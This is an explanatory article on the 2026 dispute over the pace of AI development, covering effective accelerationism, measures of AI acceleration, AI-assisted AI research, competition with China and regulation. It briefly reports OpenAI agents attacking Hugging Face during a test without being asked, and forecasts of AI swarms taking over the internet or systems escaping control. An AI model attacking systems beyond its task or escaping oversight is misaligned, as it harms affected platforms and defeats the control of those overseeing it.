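# Anxiety About the Speed of AI Development and the Divide Between Accelerationists and Safety Advocates

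## The dispute over how fast AI should advance

People who build, study and live with artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it should advance faster, more slowly or at its present rate. The answer affects what governments should require of AI companies and whether a computer scientist can work at one with a clear conscience.

Most of the dispute concerns a few frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Their staff distinguish capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, from safety research, which is meant to keep those systems understood, controlled and harmless. Much safety research is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The two kinds of research overlap in practice, since a method that makes a model follow instructions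 more closely also makes it a better product.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. There is no agreed test for either, and surveys often leave AGI undefined. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Under this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently made every important decision, even if people lived comfortably.

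Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's change of mind shows why the question became urgent in 2026. He thinks slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for now wanting a slower pace. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet. Others in the industry reject both his forecast and his call for a slower pace.

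### The two camps

Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is desirable and that efforts to slow it do more harm than good. The most visible accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that defends faster technological progress, especially in AI. A Twitter user known as Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announced the movement in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, its sympathizers came to include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Many investors, founders and officials are accelerationists without using the label. Accelerationists do not necessarily oppose safety research. Another founder of e/acc, the pseudonymous Bayeslord, has called "reliability engineering" valuable and objected to the claim that the movement wants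 nobody to work on alignment.

Safety-focused people believe that AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its development should wait for adequate safeguards. For years they were a small group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to these risks in 2005, and the concern spread among rationalists (an online community devoted to clear reasoning) and effective altruists (a movement that tries to do the most good it can). After ChatGPT made the technology famous, well-known scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, publicly backed calls for a halt. Their proposals vary. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants to pause the training of more capable models until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take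 over within six to twelve months. Amodei asks for pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without halting development.

Some safety-focused people run the companies whose speed worries them. They also share many of the accelerationists' hopes. Amodei, for example, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

The two camps do not divide neatly over when AGI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, observed in February that even people who doubt the existential risk now often expect AGI within ten years, or five. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that these people expect a long delay between AGI and AI's transformation of the physical world. People who are more worried expect that transformation to follow quickly. If Cotra is right, evidence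 about whether progress is speeding up should matter more to the dispute than predictions of when AGI will arrive.

### How much faster AI is advancing

"Acceleration" can mean a measured speed-up in recent models or the prospect of AI automating AI research. The most striking measurement concerns pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, after its first and largest stage of training.

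On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that all developers track the same quantity. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022), scored on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was kept out of training. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is in effect choosing among. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

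This does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also barely differ in loss. OpenAI's models got much better in those years, almost entirely through what came after pretraining. The flat early line therefore understates the progress of 2023 to 2025, and the ratio between the two lines exaggerates the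 speedup.

The sudden drop may also have a mundane explanation. The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and collected the gains from two years of ordinary human research at once. On that reading, the steep line reflects a backlog clearing and should flatten. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. Two broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from METR researchers, who suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which could hide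 a change in the underlying model.

Other measures also suggest a speed-up, though a smaller and earlier one. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (in hours of a human expert's time) that it completes about half the time. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for more recent models, or a factor of about 10 a year. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new Claude model was already at about 12 hours, up from five for a model released ten weeks earlier, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks left. Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.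 By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress and found it in three, around the time "reasoning" models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, progress continued at a steady rate. Developers had not been training models for those conditions, so the speed-up may be real but largest in the areas where companies have focused their training.

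### AI that does AI research

Safety advocates worry most about one source of the speed-up, recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. People use the term for both the whole loop and its beginnings, which causes some needless disagreement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor without people, and states that "we are not there yet" and may never be. Three months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, using the term to mean that AI already did a good part of the work.

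It is hard to dispute that AI does a good part of the work of AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and that the company's model Claude wrote 80% of the company's production code. But the volume of code is a poor guide to the rate of discovery.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, that growth in computing power did not explain this, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. The estimate of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the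 Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and the experiments also use computing power. In a simple model where labor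 and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must increase by a factor of four to nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. The match is suggestive, but the model is so rough that half or double that figure would have fit as well.

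The forum writer nostalgebraist offers a rival account of the same data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments still in use in late 2026, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and its coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, for the same reason, and Anthropic did so later. METR's redacted evidence may settle the question, but outsiders cannot check it.

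In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research organization Forethought treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but as weaker evidence that this will lead to runaway progress. The assessment counts against the extreme view that extra research labor barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It does not test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

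There is good evidence from several different measures that AI capabilities have been growing faster since 2024, but the claim that AI itself is now the main cause of the speedup depends heavily on one company's unpublished data. Accelerationists and safety advocates could accept both claims and still disagree about how fast AI should advance, because a faster pace brings both the benefits and the dangers sooner.

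### Three meanings of anxiety

Reports of public "anxiety" about the speed of AI conflate three things. The first is stated concern, which pollsters measure by asking people whether they are "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" worried about AI. The second is salience, or how much people think about the issue unprompted, which shows when pollsters ask an open question about the country's most important problems. The third is distress that changes how someone lives or works, for example by causing them to lose sleep, resign or abandon a degree.

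People can be concerned about the speed of AI development without thinking about it often or being distressed by it. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then give it no further thought. Most of the evidence covers stated concern, which is easy to measure. Less of it covers salience, and even less covers distress, so a poll in which a large majority say they are worried does not by itself establish that many people are losing sleep or changing careers.

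### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

- **May 2022:** Beff Jezos announces effective accelerationism on Twitter.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months.
- **May 2023:** Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sign a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI".
- **2024:** Reasoning models arrive, and OpenAI's progress roughly doubles in speed.
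- **Late 2025:** Anthropic's progress does the same.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic asks AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing.
- **November 2026:** METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic, Christiano calls for a pause, and OpenAI releases its loss figures.
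- **December 2026:** Anthropic releases its own loss curve.

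## The arguments for faster AI development

Accelerationists give five main reasons for wanting AI to advance faster: the universe tends toward greater intelligence, unrestricted markets produce more discoveries, delay causes preventable deaths, China will not slow its own development, and safety rules strengthen the largest companies. The first depends on a theory about the universe, but the other four are claims about economics, medicine and politics that many people with no interest in effective accelerationism also hold.

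### The origin of effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, trained as a theoretical physicist and then worked on machine learning at a large technology company. He quit after three years because he thought such companies attract status-seekers rather than builders. According to The New Atlantis, he sold his car, moved back in with his parents, took out a loan to start a company, and bought $100,000 worth of graphics processors.

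Early in the Covid pandemic, the movement grew out of late-night audio conversations on Twitter between Verdon and a handful of other pseudonymous users. Many of them also worked at large technology companies. They thought bureaucracy and the public backlash against the industry had made engineers ashamed of their work, and Verdon wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". The name is a jab at effective altruism.

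In July 2022 Verdon and Bayeslord set out the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they describe as "quickly put together". The list leaves the reader to fill in some steps of the argument.

### The argument from thermodynamics

The central argument of the *Notes* runs roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
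2. Life is matter of this kind. Evolution, intelligence, companies and markets continue the same process at other scales and speeds.
3. So the universe favors larger and smarter civilizations, which capture more energy.
4. So people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The physics behind the first step is real but narrower than the argument requires. Verdon and Bayeslord rely on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of "dissipative adaptation", which builds on a theorem by Gavin Crooks. For a small system that exchanges heat with its surroundings, the theorem is

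P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here P(forward) is the probability that the system follows a certain path, P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards when the outside driving is also reversed, ΔS is the total entropy produced along the forward path, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10k of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards.

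This explains why processes that give off a lot of heat are hard to undo, but it does not rank possible futures. When England compares different outcomes, their probabilities also depend on how much energy each one stores and how easily the system can reach it, so the outcome that produces the most entropy need not be the most likely. For example, a burning oil field produces entropy much faster than a research laboratory, but that does not make oil field fires more likely than laboratories.

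Even if the universe does favor smarter civilizations, it would not follow that people should help. A claim about what tends to happen cannot by itself show what anyone ought to do, a gap that philosophers associate with David Hume. A reader of the *Notes* made this point in a comment about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that her death is the "will of the universe" because the nutrients in her body can then nourish younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but the woman should still get her treatment.

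The argument also makes a political movement harder to justify. If the universe favors smarter civilizations as strongly as Verdon and Bayeslord think, such civilizations will arise without anyone promoting them on Twitter, and the tendency must be much weaker than the argument implies if a few regulators can stop it.

Accelerationists can argue from survival instead of the will of the universe. The *Notes* contain the material for this argument. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, conditions change, and a civilization that tries to stay as it is will eventually meet something it cannot handle. Anyone who wants life and intelligence to last should therefore want them to grow and adapt. This version has no is–ought gap, because it begins with something most people want. But it relies very little on thermodynamics. The conclusion depends on whether faster AI development makes survival more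 likely, which thermodynamics cannot settle, and safety advocates think it makes survival less likely.

It is also unclear whose survival is at stake. Verdon and Bayeslord have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they do not mind whether future intelligence runs on cells or chips. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to leave biology behind in order to reach the stars. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the center of the universe. They add that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared the species that would branch off from it.

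That comparison should worry human readers more than it reassures them. The Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived, and the surviving great apes live where people allow them to. An intelligent ape told in advance what its cousins would become would have had good reason to object. Verdon and Bayeslord address a related fear, that machines with no inner experience might replace conscious beings, by predicting that such "zombie" minds would lose out in evolution. The prediction requires consciousness to appear once intelligence passes a certain threshold, which they posit, and to confer an advantage, for which they give no evidence. If they are wrong, their principle would justify a future with plenty of activity but no conscious experience.

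Both founders also support aligning AI with human welfare. This makes their position more attractive but less consistent, because if human welfare matters in its own right, the growth of intelligence is not the only goal, and the two goals may conflict.

### The argument from markets

The second argument is that restrictions slow discovery by reducing the number of things people try. On this view, nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will be valuable, and people find out by trying many things and keeping what works. The argument appears in the *Notes* and again in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* lists the Twitter accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord first among its "patron saints".

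Verdon and Bayeslord support this with Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the part of the variance in fitness that offspring inherit. By analogy, suppose half of an economy's capital is in companies that grow 1% a year and half is in companies that grow 5%. The average growth rate is 3% and the variance is 0.0004, so the average rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year as the faster companies become a larger share of the economy. If every company grew at 3%, the variance would be zero and the average would not change.

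Andreessen reaches the same conclusion through the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices carry information scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which no central planner can fully collect. He calls the market a "discovery machine". His main example of the harm caution can do is nuclear power, where he blames the precautionary principle (the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe) for "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake" in Western society in his lifetime. His argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and he holds the opposite view of humanity's place. He believes that machines work for people, that people are "the ultimate resource", and that there should be at least 50 billion people.

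The market argument works well for most technologies because most failures are small. A bad app loses its users, its investors lose their money, and others learn from the mistake. This process requires that some participants can fail while the rest carry on, but there is only one human civilization. If one AI developer could do irreversible harm to everybody, each additional developer would add another chance of that happening. For example, if ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster, there would be a nearly 10% chance of at least one disaster. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any risk that survivors cannot learn from.

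Verdon and Bayeslord would reply that central control has the same weakness. A regulator works from simple models of a complicated society, receives information that has degraded on its way up the hierarchy, and can become corrupt. If everyone depends on one authority, its mistakes affect everyone. This is a serious objection to a world agency that decides who may train which models, but a much weaker one to requiring companies to test their models, since companies could still build different things and several independent bodies could do the testing.

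Prices also leave out harm to people outside the trade. Andreessen describes a willing buyer and a willing seller who both gain, but if the buyer uses an AI model to shut down a hospital, the price does not reflect the patients' losses. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs his science and technology council, would address this by using product liability, rather than an approval process, to discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid doing harm because they must pay for it.

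Dario Amodei thinks liability alone is not enough and wants regulation as well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, because the incentives do not align. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it equally from harm that would bankrupt it and harm a thousand times worse. Liability suits the moderate harms that the market argument also handles well, but it is least useful against the extreme harms over which the two camps disagree.

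### The argument from benefits

Andreessen believes that AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics, and that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He concludes that any slowdown in AI development will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls those deaths "a form of murder".

Andreessen also argues that technology is the only source of economic growth that can continue indefinitely, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He says most of that growth goes to the public, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the other 98%. If AI follows this pattern, a delay costs the public about fifty times what it costs the companies. However,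 Nordhaus's figure is an average over past innovations, and it may not fit an industry in which a few companies own most of the computing power.

A year's delay in a cure is a real loss to the people who die in that year, and they count even though nobody can name them. Andreessen is wrong to call causing such a delay murder, but the argument doesn't depend on that word. Murder means killing someone deliberately, and by his standard every voter who preferred a tax cut to more medical research would be guilty of it.

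Leading safety advocates accept that delay does harm, and Amodei knows this from experience. He writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago.

One objection is that patients are waiting for more than stronger models, since a new drug must go through years of clinical trials and hospitals take time to adopt it. Companies could also do much more with the models they have. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that in August 2026 Amodei said "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world. If training of new models slowed, people could still use existing ones to look for cures. An accelerationist can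 answer that the hardest diseases may need stronger models, and that starting sooner gets a drug to patients sooner even if trials take just as long. Both points are reasonable. They mean that a delay in training leads to more deaths, but probably fewer than an equally long delay in the cures themselves.

A more basic problem is that the argument includes the harm caused by delay but leaves out the risks of haste. If hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely, the same patients could lose their cures along with everything else. The benefits argument therefore supports going faster only if slowing down would reduce the danger too little to make up for the harm caused by delay, which can partly be calculated.

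### The argument from competition with China

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". As an argument against slowing AI, the point has four steps:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a large economic and military advantage.
2. If the United States slows down, China will not.
3. China would then catch up or take the lead.
4. It would be worse for the world if an authoritarian government had the lead.

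Sacks wrote in August that a regulator for AI would be a "DMV for AI" (after the American offices that issue driving licenses, known for their long queues) and would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". This argument has wide support outside the accelerationist camp. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The disagreement is over how much the United States can slow down without falling behind.

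The United States has a large lead over China in computing power. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and it makes fewer of them. Multiplying the two gaps, Somala and Bye (2026) find in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China's advantage is electricity. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) describe a vast expansion of China's power supply,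 which could narrow the gap, though extra power is of limited use without enough chips.

The American lead in model quality is much smaller. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts it at three to six months, now growing to nine. Chinese companies stayed that close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centers just outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three practices.

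If the United States leads China by nine months or less, a one-year US pause would seem to give up that lead. But this assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed, and its companies have partly been following the work of American companies. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have no better models to copy and would have to find the next advances themselves, with a fraction of the computing power. A pause would probably shrink the US lead, but by less than the length of the pause.

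The slowdown that Amodei proposes is also much shorter than a year. His November plan would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If the wait delayed every generation by its full length and China lost no time, a nine-month lead would last three or four generations. This estimate is pessimistic because companies can do other work while they wait, but a three-month lead could disappear in a single generation. The competition argument therefore has some force even against a modest plan, and would have more if the lead shrank again.

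American chip policy may affect the country's lead over China more than a delay of a few months would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Amodei accordingly pairs his plan with support for three bills on chips, and Mowshowitz summarizes his answer to the China argument as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China can therefore support withholding the chips and slowing down a little, but cannot consistently cite China as a reason to speed up while selling it the chips.

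China might also accept some constraints. Kahn points out that its rules on data labeling and on marking AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. Those rules concern content and have little to do with the danger of powerful models, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer to slow down together. The incident-reporting hotline that the two governments agreed to set up in September is somewhat better evidence, because it deals with accidents that both would want to avoid.

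Finally, the competition argument assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI will also control it. If a system escapes its developers' control, it matters much less which country they live in, so the argument is more persuasive to people who mainly fear misuse by governments than to people who mainly fear the AI itself.

### The argument from concentrated power

Many of the costs of regulation are similar for large and small companies. A $10 million compliance program would take half the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million a year, but only about 0.015% of Anthropic's, which was running at $65 billion a year in August. Strict rules can therefore drive out small competitors and leave the market to companies that can afford to comply. If those companies also helped write the rules, critics call the result "regulatory capture", meaning that regulation serves the industry it should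 restrain. In 2023, Andreessen listed regulatory capture among his enemies, alongside monopolies and cartels.

Beyond their concern about competition, accelerationists fear that a few companies and a government could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. Sacks wrote in an August post, quoted by Kahn, that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's own side considers it too powerful to concentrate. Sacks thereby concedes a good deal to safety advocates, since his argument assumes that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands.

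Sacks made the charge again when Amodei published his plan on November 30. Besides the waiting period, the plan would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei also suggested the government should be able to block training or releases. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks called these requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks the plan suits a company with a single family of models but does not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

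Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports exempt small companies. In an August post archived by the newsletter The Code, he cites California's AI safety law SB 53, which has a $500 million threshold. He also wants a slowdown to apply only to the very best models, not to companies that are catching up. A law that worked this way would hold back the leaders and let others draw closer. Accelerationists should, by their own standard, count this in its favor, since more companies would be competing near the frontier.

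Much then depends on which models the law covers, and Sacks has a strong point about this. In October he criticized a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and that Sacks warned this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

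A rough calculation supports him. An Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in training. At that rate, 10^25 calculations take about seven million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at a rent of two dollars an hour. A well-funded startup can afford that, and the price will fall as chips improve. The companies that most people call "frontier" spend far more. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each.

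Andreessen's own firm, a16z, proposes a remedy in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, which argues that thresholds based on computing power or training cost are unlikely to protect startups, but that thresholds based on revenue might. Amodei had praised the exemptions in SB 53 for much the same reason, so the two camps are closer on this point than their language suggests. A bill that applied only to companies with very large revenues would answer most of Sacks's objection about fixed costs.

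Safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Laws that do more to protect small companies also leave more of these models unregulated. Lawmakers cannot avoid this trade-off with better drafting, and it will get harder as it becomes cheap to build models with abilities that only the largest have today.

Each side also questions the other's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants AI regulation but does not trust Amodei to shape it, because Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to go public. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. Both men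 could gain from the policies they recommend, which is a reason to check each policy's effects but does not show what those effects would be. OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on the same day as Amodei, but this does not settle the question of motive, because large companies would do so if they wanted to shut out rivals and also if they were frightened.

A lack of rules does not guarantee competition either. Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they face more regulation than AI companies do under federal law. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but the comparison is limited because an AI company can need a billion dollars' worth of chips. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing power is so expensive, and that freely downloadable models only partly solve the problem, since running them also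 takes computing power. The accelerationists' fear of concentration is reasonable, but leaving the industry alone would address only the part caused by regulation, and the main cause is the cost of computing power.

Their fear of government power is better supported. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the British government began to study the effects of losing access to such models. The administration imposed the restriction without any of the legislation that Amodei proposes. Even Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed" power, though it wants the government to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Whether a law can grant that ability without granting overly broad power depends on who decides, on what evidence, and whether a company can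 appeal.

### Accelerationism in 2026

Effective accelerationism never had a policy program. In early 2024 The New Atlantis called it a "cultural mirror" that reflected the mood of people who build technology, and reported an informal poll in which the movement's followers split about evenly between left and right. The name has inspired variations, including Vitalik Buterin's "defensive accelerationism", which favors technologies that protect people. The label plays little part in the policy disputes of 2026, and it is unclear how many people still use it.

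The movement's conclusions have been more influential than its philosophy. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump's attitude to AI as "all gas, no brakes". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggests that fears of AI are "becoming a panic". The investor Gavin Baker complains that Amodei's warnings turn the public against AI and endanger America's lead. Andreessen's firm began the year by reposting *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), a 2023 conversation about his manifesto. In the Washington debate, these people talk about growth, China, startups and the dangers of a powerful regulator, and they can make those arguments without the movement's ideas about entropy.

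Not all advocates of faster development insist that every company should go as fast as it can. In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop asking for anything in return. This is consistent with the market argument, since a company that chooses caution is one more experiment. Amodei has partly followed this advice by delaying training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to competitors that don't, and one of those competitors may then create the danger it hoped to avoid. Amodei wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

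## The arguments for slowing AI development

Safety advocates argue that AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's understanding of how to control them, that some of the resulting failures could be impossible to undo, and that competition keeps any one company from waiting until it understands its own models. They conclude that developers need to slow down together. This conclusion depends on all three claims. If people could repair every failure, companies could learn by trial and error, as the makers of most technologies do. And if competition didn't keep companies from waiting, each could slow down without a law or a treaty.

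### Capabilities and control

Learning to control a new kind of model takes time, because researchers have to find out what it can do, notice when it misbehaves, work out why, and retrain it. Suppose they need 18 months to learn how to control models of a certain strength, and those models are two years away. They will finish with six months to spare. If capabilities start to advance twice as fast, the models will arrive in one year, and the researchers will be six months late unless they work one and a half times as fast.

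Safety advocates worry about recursive self-improvement partly because AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration it measured at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI assistance alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They work for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before METR's assessment, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their forecasts could also move back, because they changed this much in response to one report, and Anthropic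 redacted much of the evidence behind it.

Accelerationists can reply that AI speeds up safety research too. If it doubled the speed of both, the researchers in the example would need nine months for their work and have twelve. But the two kinds of research may not benefit equally. Capabilities research has clear measures of success, such as a test score, which an AI system can work towards for days without supervision. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model is trustworthy, and people would be relying on AI systems to check other AI systems before they knew whether to trust the checkers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous".

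Some people inside the companies agree that there is a gap. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who wrote in September that the company does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". Superintelligence does not exist yet, and Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice. The evidence that control is falling behind is therefore mostly about where AI is heading.

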